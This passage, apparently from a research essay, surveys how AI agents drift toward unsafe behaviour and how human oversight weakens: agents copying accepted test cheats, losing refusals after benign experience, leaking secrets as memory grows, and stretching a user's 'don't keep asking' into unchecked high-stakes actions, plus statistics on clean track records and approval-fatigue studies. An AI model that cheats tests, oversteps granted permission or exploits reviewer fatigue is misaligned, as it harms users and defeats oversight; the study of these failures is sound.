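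These experiments meet the first two conditions of the test, since every agent's instructions stated the rule and agents repeatedly broke it. The third condition is an absence of noticed harm, and most of the team experiments had something stronger, a check that approved the violation. It is less certain whether the agents' view of what was acceptable changed. Vaid considers two explanations, that an accepted cheat acts as permission and that it shows agents a method that works.

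There is evidence that agents copy cheats both because the cheats appear to be permitted and because they show a method. Among lone agents that had seen no cheat but were told only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and were not told this. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Those results suggest that permission matters. But after an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated, which suggests that the method mattered too.

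The change was also much faster and less durable than the one Vaughan describes. A single example was enough, and the effect depended heavily on what the agent could still see. Among agents that moved to a new problem within the same conversation, 70% cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were much closer, at 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Vaid compares the behavior to human conformity, in which people follow what they see others do, and that seems to describe it better than normalization of deviance does.

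The closest parallel to NASA is the role of precedent. When the record did not label a cheat, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat limited cheating to 20%. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the same warning. At NASA, too, objections carried less weight after a formal review had accepted the erosion.

### Safety after harmless experience

Other studies find that agents can become less safe even when their history contains only legitimate work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent summarize strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding instructions before this, but only 54.4% when given the summaries, although the model had not changed.

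Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found a similar decline in seven models. Their agents stored lessons from harmless tasks and retrieved the relevant ones later. With these lessons, GPT-4o carried out 51% of a set of harmful browser tasks, up from 37%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 22%, up from 17%. To check whether longer instructions alone caused the increase, the researchers replaced the lessons with extra description of the same length. The rates fell back to 38% and 17%.

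Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents learned from the lessons how to complete tasks but not when to refuse. Retrieving more lessons made the agents less safe, and none of the models recovered as experience accumulated. Adding examples of refusal helped, but the agents then also refused some harmless requests. This isn't normalization of deviance, because the agents learned the habit of acting from earlier tasks in which acting was right and didn't depart from any standard.

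*Remembering More, Risking More* uses language closer to Vaughan's. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) filled the memory of agents on OpenClaw and a similar platform with up to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of routine developer conversations. They then gave the agents 20 tasks in which an agent might need to read a password or key but should never reveal it. In all seven combinations of model and platform, agents leaked these secrets more often as the memory grew, and no agent flagged the problem.

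The researchers suggest that routine talk about configurations and services made access to secrets seem ordinary, which they call "context normalization", and that a larger memory diluted the agent's attention to safety instructions. The results fit both explanations. In a separate experiment with office assistants, most of the effect remained when the researchers shuffled the order of past interactions. Order is essential to Vaughan's account, in which each accepted anomaly became a precedent for the next, so "normalization" is only an analogy here.

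An agent's record can get worse because its work has changed, even if the agent has not. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on a mailbox from the energy company Enron, violations accumulated over time even without memory, because the mail grew more sensitive as the company approached collapse. In real deployments, it is easy to mistake this effect for a change in the agent. Their comparison of memory sizes avoided that mistake by using the same tasks at every size.

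*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) is the study most relevant to permission creep because it starts with a user relaxing control. Agents did minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then gave new sessions of the same model these notes and a simulated high-stakes task, such as changing where a large payment would go. When they had no notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without a necessary check less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

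Of the 599 notes that the researchers rated, 93% gave wider permission than the user had. But even the unedited transcript of the chore raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60%, so better notes would solve only part of the problem. Vaid, by contrast, found that most of the effect disappeared when only notes were passed on. The results probably differ because Liang and colleagues' agents were recording what they took to be the user's standing preferences.

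The same study found that legitimate repairs could lead to cheating. Agents spent ten sessions updating tests that were out of date, then faced tests that conflicted with the specification. Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% without notes to 74% with them, while Claude Fable 5's rose only from 18% to 19%. Liang and colleagues tested mostly Anthropic's models and designed the high-stakes scenarios to expose harm, so these figures don't show how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use.

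Here too the earlier behavior was appropriate, and the agents erred by applying it too widely. They could have taken the high-stakes actions from the start and were held back only by their habit of asking, so their authority in the strict sense did not grow. But a user who relied on that habit would have lost a safeguard on large payments by telling the agents they didn't need to ask about an old to-do file.

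## What a run without incidents proves

People often extend an agent's authority after an uneventful run, a period in which nobody noticed a harmful incident. Such a run is evidence that the agent works, and simple statistics show how strong that evidence is. Suppose staff are still in the months of checking every reply the support-mailbox agent drafts, and they find nothing wrong with the first ten. How often might the agent still get one wrong?

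### What clean actions rule out

Let ε be the agent's failure rate, the share of its actions that are wrong. If this rate is constant and the actions are independent, the agent gets N actions in a row right with probability (1 − ε)^N. An agent that fails half the time would get ten in a row right only about once in a thousand tries, while one that fails one time in ten would do so 35% of the time. Ten correct actions in a row are therefore strong evidence against a 50% failure rate but weak evidence against a 10% rate.

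To turn this into a bound, pick a small probability δ and solve for ε in the equation

(1 − ε)^N = δ

Any failure rate above ε = 1 − δ^(1/N) would have produced a record of N clean actions with a probability below δ, so the record rules out those rates with confidence 1 − δ. For ten clean actions at 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ε is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. Ruling out every rate above a chosen ε takes N = ln δ / ln(1 − ε) clean actions, rounded up. At 95% confidence, ε ≈ 3/N is a good approximation for all but the shortest records.

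| Clean actions in a row | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence | Chance that the next action fails (uniform prior) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% |
| 59 | 5% | 1.6% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.33% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.033% |

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use this formula to criticize a common rule that lets an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. They point out that ten approvals are not enough to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. Taneja and Weber have a commercial interest in the question because they work for Pheo, which sells software for deciding when an agent may stop asking for approval, but the formula is standard.

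The last column of the table gives the chance that the next action fails, which is different from the 26%. It uses Bayesian statistics, which starts from a belief about ε and updates it on the evidence. The starting belief here is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The calculation then weights each rate by (1 − ε)^N, the probability that it would have produced the clean record, and the weighted average of the rates is 1/(N + 2). After ten clean drafts, the chance that the next one is wrong is therefore 1 in 12.

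The 1 in 12 chance of an error is more useful to someone about to read one more draft. A firm that plans to let the agent act alone thousands of times should care more about the high error rates it hasn't ruled out. Under the same prior, an agent with ten clean actions has a 52% chance of completing ten more without an error, and about a 1% chance of completing a thousand.

Even these figures may be too favorable, because an agent's actions are rarely independent. If all 59 drafts answer the same question about a late delivery, they are closer to one test than to 59. Taneja and Weber therefore treat the required numbers as minimums. They also warn that a low failure rate per action can still mean frequent failures. At a rate of 0.5%, a thousand unattended actions would produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

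When many agents are running, some can also have clean records by luck. If 100 firms each have an agent that fails on 5% of its actions, about five of those agents will get through their first 59 actions without an error. Their owners will seem to have the strongest case for giving them more authority, although these agents are no better than the other 95.

### When each failure resets the count

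Suppose a firm requires 59 approvals in a row and resets the count to zero whenever a reviewer rejects an action, as Taneja and Weber's software does. If the agent's true failure rate is 5%, each new count has a probability of 0.95^59, or about 4.8%, of reaching 59. On average, about 20 counts will end in a rejection before one succeeds. These failed counts average 17 actions each, including the rejected one, for a total of about 333 actions. With the final 59, the firm should expect to review about 392 actions. In general, the expected number of reviews is (1 − p^N) / ((1 − p)p^N), where p is the success rate, 1 − ε, and N is the required number of consecutive approvals.

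If the tolerance is 1% and an agent fails exactly that often, it would need about 1,900 reviews. At 0.1%, it would need about 19,000. Taneja and Weber use a test in which an agent installed add-on packages to estimate how much work it would take to reach 392 reviews. The agent needed 2.7 approvals for ordinary commands per package, so it would have to install roughly 143 packages. They consider several hundred approvals plausible for frequent actions with minor consequences. For rarer actions, they treat the calculation as a guide to what nobody can responsibly automate yet.

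Resetting the count also weakens the bound. Reviewers reject about 20 of those 392 actions, which is the 5% rate that the firm wanted to rule out, but a manager who looks only at the last 59 sees no rejections. Even an agent that fails 10% of the time will eventually produce 59 clean actions in a row, after about 5,000 actions on average. The 95% confidence holds only if the firm chose in advance which 59 actions to count, so the best streak in a long history doesn't provide it. A firm that keeps resetting the count should look at the agent's whole record, including the rejections.

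### Why the bound does not cover wider authority

Suppose staff have checked 299 drafts and found no errors, so the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate for drafts is below 1%. It now wants the agent to send replies unchecked and, later, to merge and delete customer records. The 1% bound does not apply to this wider authority, for four reasons.

The agent has no track record of deleting anything, so N is zero for deletions and the formula rules out no failure rate. Its drafts are some evidence, since drafting and deleting both require it to work out which customer an email is about, but nobody knows how much weight they deserve. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, described the same problem with aircraft. They asked whether building an automatic landing system is similar enough to building electronic flight controls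 for success with one to count toward the other, and concluded that no convincing measure of similarity exists.

The record also comes from a period when a person reviewed the agent's work, and the firm is about to end that review. Suppose the agent gets 5% of drafts wrong, and staff quietly correct nine out of ten of these before sending them. Customers then see errors in 0.5% of replies, and a manager who judges by complaints will think that is the agent's error rate. When the staff stop checking, customers will see errors in 5% of replies, although the agent has not changed. If the reviewer was catching the bad cases, Taneja and Weber write, "a clean run is evidence about the reviewer, not about the agent". They know of no way to work out the agent's own error rate from the approval record alone. Logging every correction as a failure would give the firm a closer estimate, but it would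 still miss the errors the reviewer doesn't notice.

A third problem is that the agent or its environment may have changed since the firm collected the record. Littlewood and Strigini write that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. An attempted fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by it. The same caution applies when a vendor replaces an agent's model, which is a much larger change than most fixes. Zhang and Zhang add that past success does not show that an agent can resist an attacker's instructions or that a new tool has the same limits as the old one.

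Finally, some failures may have gone unnoticed. If staff notice only a fraction d of the agent's errors, the calculation bounds the rate of noticed errors, dε, and the true rate can be 1/d times as high. If staff notice half of all errors and see none in 59 actions, the agent could still be failing up to 10% of the time. If they notice one error in ten, it could be failing up to half the time. This problem is probably worse for customer records than for drafts, because someone reads a draft straight away, while a wrongly merged record may look normal until the customer calls. The agent may even produce the evidence itself. Zhang and Zhang note that the same session that stands to gain authority often produces the test results and task histories that would justify the increase.

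### The same error rate with more at stake

Even if the error rate carried over to the agent's later work, errors there would cost much more. The expected loss per action is the failure rate times the loss from one failure. The table below applies a 5% failure rate to every stage of the support-mailbox example. This assumption favors the agent, because 59 clean drafts support the 5% bound only for drafts. The dollar figures are illustrative.

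| Action | Loss from one error | Expected loss per action at a 5% failure rate | Clean actions it would take to bring the expected loss down to $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft that staff check | $2 | $0.10 | 59 |
| Reply sent unchecked | $50 | $2.50 | 1,497 |
| Edit to a customer record | $200 | $10 | 5,990 |
| Bulk merge or deletion | $20,000 | $1,000 | about 600,000 |

The expected loss rises 10,000-fold from the first row to the last, although the agent is no more likely to make a mistake. Since 5% is an upper bound, the true expected loss may be much lower. The Bayesian estimate after 59 clean actions is 1 in 61, which reduces the expected loss from a bulk deletion from $1,000 to about $330, still far more than the expected loss from a draft.

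The last column shows how much evidence the firm would need to keep the expected loss at its original level. At ten bulk operations a month, collecting 600,000 clean ones would take about 5,000 years. Not every firm needs to be this strict, since a bulk deletion may save far more work than a draft does and can justify a larger expected loss. But the expected loss is an average, so it can hide a loss that the firm could not survive. A good record also does not reduce the loss when an error happens, as Taneja and Weber point out for unrecoverable actions.

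### Failure rates too low to demonstrate

Engineers faced such numbers decades ago in aircraft software, which was usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini asked how much testing without a failure would justify believing in such a rate. They found that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for some time without failing has a 50% chance of running for the same time again without failing. To have even odds of a billion hours without a failure, the observer would need to have already seen a billion hours without one, or about 114,000 years.

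Prior knowledge is of limited help. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a program must have even odds of running for a million hours without failure, but the engineers can test it for only a thousand hours. To conclude that the program meets the requirement, they would essentially have to believe it did before the test began. Almost all of their confidence would come from that initial belief, and Littlewood and Strigini could find little evidence to justify such strong beliefs about software.

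In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, which would run for 10 billion hours on average before it failed. Engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure, and even with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. Satisfactory statistics would require more than one failure, so the tests would have to run even longer.

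Some software does turn out to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime per year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers learned this by operating very many copies, and testing alone could not have shown it beforehand.

Some agent operations can be tested much faster than they occur in real use, which gives agents an advantage over flight controls. Butler and Finelli calculated that enough testing might be feasible for a system that rarely receives inputs but can be tested quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the 1.14 million years fall to 16 days. The support-mailbox agent's bulk operations are somewhat like this, because they are rare and the firm could rehearse them on copies of its database. If each rehearsal took a minute,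 100 copies running in parallel could complete 600,000 rehearsals in about four days.

Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes far longer than running the program. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that faster computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They argue that this shifts doubt from the length of the test to the test setup and the method for recognizing failures. They also reject the common reading that their earlier paper set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can demonstrate, since that depends on the system and the evidence available. For a customer database, a rehearsal would need realistic records and requests, and a reliable way to tell whether two merged records belonged to the same person.

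### Why people overrate clean records

Few people calculate these bounds before giving an agent more access. They rely on a general impression of how things have gone, and psychologists have found that such impressions tend to underweight near misses and rare events.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a late correction. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager similarly for the near miss and the success, but significantly differently for the failure. The participants apparently judged the manager by how the mission turned out, even when chance had helped save it. NASA's engineers faced the same temptation to judge by outcome each time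 a shuttle came back with a damaged O-ring.

Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses affect people's own decisions. Participants made daily operating decisions in a computer exercise and could consult estimates of wheel damage. Everyone saw the same failure data, but the group that also read a paragraph about earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often. Its members felt less at risk, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Their choices are therefore hard to explain as sensible learning from a good record, which would work by changing that estimate. The result also suggests that telling managers the correct failure rate may not be enough to change how safe they feel an agent is.

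How people interpret a near miss seems to matter. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes the abstract of another paper by Tinsley and Dillon, written with Matthew Cronin. That paper found that people underestimate later danger and take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. If a support worker happens to spot a refund addressed to the wrong customer just before it goes out, the firm could take this as proof that its checks work, or as a sign that the next misdirected refund might get through.

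Rare failures cause a related problem, because a short record often contains none. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment in which 100 students each received three of six problems, each a choice between two gambles. Half of the students read a description of the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons and could click each one as often as they liked to sample outcomes before making a choice for real money.

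One problem closely resembles deciding whether to trust an agent with something important. Students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among those who read a description of the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by sampling. Of those who sampled, all 12 students who had seen the big loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected.

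The main reason seems to be that the students took small samples. They typically drew 15 times, about 7 from each button. Someone who draws 7 times has a 48% chance of never seeing an event with a probability of 10%. Across all six problems, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than expected. The students also gave more weight to their most recent draws. The second half of a student's draws correctly predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. If an agent made an error in March and then ran without incident through June, a manager with the same habit would give the error too little weight.

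Psychologists disagree about how much of this is bias. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe an objection from Fox and Hadar, who attribute the result to sampling error: the students responded reasonably to what they saw but happened to see too few rare events. Barron and Ursino argue that people underweight rare events even after accounting for sampling error. If Fox and Hadar are right, a manager with a longer record or statistics from other firms should judge an agent fairly well, but if people also underweight the rare events they do see, the manager may remain overconfident even with better data.

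These experiments used small sums and brief exercises, and none involved AI agents. They also don't show that people always take too much risk. Hertwig and colleagues note that people who read a description tend to give rare events too much weight. Someone who knows agents mainly from news reports of deleted databases may therefore be too cautious, while a colleague who has used one every day without trouble may be too relaxed.

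### What a track record is worth

Ignoring a good record would also be a mistake. Under a uniform prior, just ten clean actions reduce the estimated chance of failure on the next one from 1 in 2 to 1 in 12. The uniform prior is also too pessimistic for most agents, because it treats failure rates of 90% and 1% as equally likely. Vendors test their models, and other firms may have used the same agent for similar work, so a firm can often justify a more favorable prior.

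The firm should also compare the agent with the people who would otherwise do the work. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about surgical robots. Because surgeons are known to make mistakes, even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients. If the firm's own staff get 2% of replies wrong, it doesn't need to show that the agent almost never fails. After 149 replies without an error, the firm can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 2%.

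Keeping a check has costs too. Suppose the agent writes 10,000 replies a month and staff spend three minutes checking each one, or 500 hours a month. After 2,995 carefully checked replies without an error, the firm can put the failure rate below 0.1%, so without the check it should expect at most about ten bad replies a month. At $50 each, they would cost $500, much less than 500 hours of staff time. If the 2,995 replies were typical and the agent hasn't changed, the firm has good grounds to stop checking every reply, but no comparable grounds for allowing bulk deletions.

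Organizations can also learn from near misses. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes a study by Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, which found that airlines improve their safety this way. A firm could likewise record each bad reply that staff caught at the last moment. It could then estimate the agent's failure rate much better from a quarter with six such catches and no incidents than from the lack of incidents alone.

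## How human checking changes as the record lengthens

The value of a count of approved replies depends on how carefully staff checked them. The firm has learned a lot about its agent if staff read the last of 2,995 replies as carefully as the first, but very little if they stopped reading after the first fifty. The approval log looks the same in both cases. Studies published by several research groups in 2026 help show which is more likely.

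### One dangerous command per session

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment and answer permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior mattered.

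Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier behind auto mode, which reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier let through, so adding a person behind it would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%.

People also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early on, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Part of the human decline may reflect differences between the testers, because each saw only one dangerous command, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in either group.

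Even early in a session, before it could have worn anyone down, about five in six dangerous commands got through. Some testers may already have been in the habit of approving prompts. Prompts can also be hard to judge, even for someone who isn't tired. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

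Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were also not working on their own code, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. A developer with access to a live customer database might read more closely. But people usually try harder when they know someone is evaluating them. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for any particular firm, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor before approval prompts looked like a strong safeguard.

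A clean record also proves less when reviewers miss failures. If they noticed every failure, 59 approvals in a row would rule out failure rates above about 5%. If they notice only 13.6% of failures, the same record rules out only rates above about 36%, and if they notice 5%, it rules out practically nothing.

Data from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, slightly more than the 93% in Anthropic's earlier post. A careful reader would also approve most of them, since most commands are harmless. But when Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. That is plausible, but the two rates measure different things, since users can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. At the least, the rejection rate for plans shows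 that users do push back when an agent gives them something readable before the work begins. A plan also requires only one decision, while users may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day.

### Code reviewers over seven months

An experiment that lasts one session can't show what happens over months. Code review can be studied over longer periods because GitHub, the website where many programmers share code, keeps a public record of who approved what. When an agent finishes some work, it submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. A human reviewer can then approve it, ask for changes or just comment.

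*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used these records to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents between January and July 2025, writing 11,429 reviews in total. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

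Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% did not change. The overall rise in approval between halves was smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%. The rise did not seem to come from easier work, since the typical pull request stayed about the same size. Experience also predicted approval much better than the date did.

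In January, reviewers in these projects approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of those written by people. By June, they were approving agents' work about 10 percentage points more often than people's. If reviewers had just become more lenient in general, they should have approved more human work too. These figures compare whole groups of reviews because few individuals had reviewed enough of both kinds for a direct comparison.

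The study did not measure code quality. Vendors updated the agents during 2025, and if the updates improved their code, reviewers were right to approve it more often. Yu and colleagues argue that the drop in comments points to habituation, because a reviewer with well-founded trust would still inspect the code as closely. They found that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But a reviewer who inspects good code closely and finds nothing wrong also has nothing to write, which weakens this evidence.

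A follow-up on the same reviewers, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), adds to that doubt. It confirmed the rise in approval. Although the reviewers wrote fewer comments, it found no decline in the length of individual comments or in how often they referred to specific code or asked for something definite. It also describes approval of human-written code as flat, whereas the first paper reported a decline. According to the follow-up, the cleanest test of whether the agents' code had improved would be the rate of defects found after approval.

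*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 months of data on 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their merged pull requests with the help of AI. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without any comment, and automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did. Yet two rough measures of defects stayed flat: the share of changes that developers later reversed and the number of fixes after merging.

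This is the best evidence that lighter human review can be harmless, but it is limited. Developers reverse only the mistakes they notice, and the automated reviewers may have caught mistakes that people no longer looked for. The share of pull requests written by AI also reached about 90% only near the end of the period, so problems that develop slowly had little time to appear.

### What developers report about their own habits

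Unlike code review, which happens after an agent has done its work, approval prompts come before an action. No public record shows how people answer these prompts, so researchers have had to ask people directly. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

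About a third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. After an agent had performed reliably several times, 31.8% paid less attention. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another described having three hours to deliver something and reading none of it.

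However, 76.6% of the same people said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because a person may click "allow" out of fatigue or haste. This conclusion applies directly to any system that offers a standing approval after enough identical answers.

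Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. For at least one type, 64% said often or very often. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for reaching the internet or outside services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers can therefore review code carefully but not the commands that produce it, even though a command can delete data without leaving a trace in the code.

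Developers who knew about the risks did not review agents' actions more closely either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and face more prompts, but a difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They surveyed each person only once, so they can't show whether habits had changed. Approving a familiar, low-risk command at a glance can also be reasonable.

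Self-reports probably understate the problem, since people often don't notice when their checking lapses. In the laboratory study *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants missed the defect in 43 of 71 such tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who used agents more were no better at finding the defects.

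### Older research on watching machines

Psychologists have studied this kind of failure since the 1940s. Norman Mackworth wanted to know how long radar operators could usefully watch a screen, so he had people watch a pointer that moved in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They began to miss more double steps after about half an hour. He described this effect, which researchers now call the vigilance decrement, in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948).

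Mackworth's observers had no machine to rely on, but later researchers found that people who supervise a reliable automatic system check it less, especially when they have other work to do. They called this automation complacency. Lisanne Bainbridge had already pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating routine work leaves a person to step in when the machine fails, but removes the practice that person needs to do it well. Wu and colleagues make the same point about coding agents, that the less often they fail, the less practiced people are at catching the failures that remain.

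Even people who are paying attention miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did, because searchers who rarely find anything learn to give up sooner.

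This research implies that a person checking a better agent could miss a larger share of its dangerous requests. The person sees fewer of them, gets less practice at catching them and has more reason to relax. The person ends up safer only if the number of dangerous requests falls faster than the share missed rises.

These older studies didn't test people reading shell commands, and the decline isn't inevitable. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automatic system more thoroughly. The paper proposes using this effect at AI companies by having independent auditors question staff about work that their agents did.

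### Trust, overload or habituation

At least three explanations could account for lighter checking. People may have good reason to trust the agent, they may have more to check than time allows, or a long series of harmless requests may have dulled their attention. All three predict more approvals, so a rising approval rate can't distinguish them. They differ in other respects:

| | Justified trust | Overload | Habituation |
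|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that get through | No increase | More when the workload rises | More as the harmless record lengthens, at any workload |
| Work that gets less scrutiny | Only the kinds that have gone well | Everything in the queue | Whatever looks familiar |
| What restores careful checking | Signs that the agent has got worse | Fewer requests or more reviewers | A surprise, perhaps only briefly |

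Justified trust fits the flat reversals at the software firm and developers' reports that they look harder at deletions than at other requests. It may also explain much of the rise in approval on GitHub. It doesn't fit the results from the 1,053 testers, because every planted command was clearly dangerous and earlier good behavior didn't make it safe to approve. It is also hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' survey. The 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. If people matched their checking to the risk, these developers should have been the most careful.

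There is plenty of evidence that reviewers are overloaded. The software firm's reviewers had twice as many pull requests each, and on GitHub the typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human reviewers' comments per line had fallen. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which draws on interviews with 24 developers who review a great deal of code, describes fatigue that leads to shallow or skipped review. But overload alone should affect all of a reviewer's work, so it doesn't explain why approval rose for agents' code on GitHub while approval of people's code in the same projects was flat or falling.

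*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people made worse decisions with fewer prompts, which suggests that overload is not the main cause. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group answered a prompt for every action. Another first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, choosing to always allow it, never allow it or be asked each time.

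The group that answered all 18 prompts approved 40% of the requests for actions outside the task. The group with rules saw only about 11 prompts each but approved 67% of such requests. People in that group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. The 67% excludes some requests that their strictest choices had already removed, but that doesn't account for the gap. When actions the rules settled automatically are included, 60% of all actions outside the task went ahead in the group with rules, compared with 40% in the other.

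Yan compared whole designs, so the cause is uncertain. People who have just written rules may feel they have already dealt with the risk. Yan also recruited some of the group with rules later, without random assignment. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will read more carefully if they have less to read. The group that saw every prompt let through 94% of the actions the task required, which shows that people can discriminate under good conditions. Its prompts were in plain language, and the whole study took about 11 minutes.

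Habituation best explains the decline among Anthropic's testers, although tiredness within a session would produce the same pattern. The laboratory study by Dissanayake and colleagues has a small result that tiredness can't easily explain. Participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one in which the agent had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. One more short task adds little to anyone's workload, and one correct result is very weak evidence that an agent has become reliable. But 11 tasks from six people is a tiny sample, and visible failures made no difference to detection overall.

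*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both told the US government's standards institute that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability of confirmation prompts. Google DeepMind also anticipates attacks that wear down a reviewer with harmless requests before making a harmful one.

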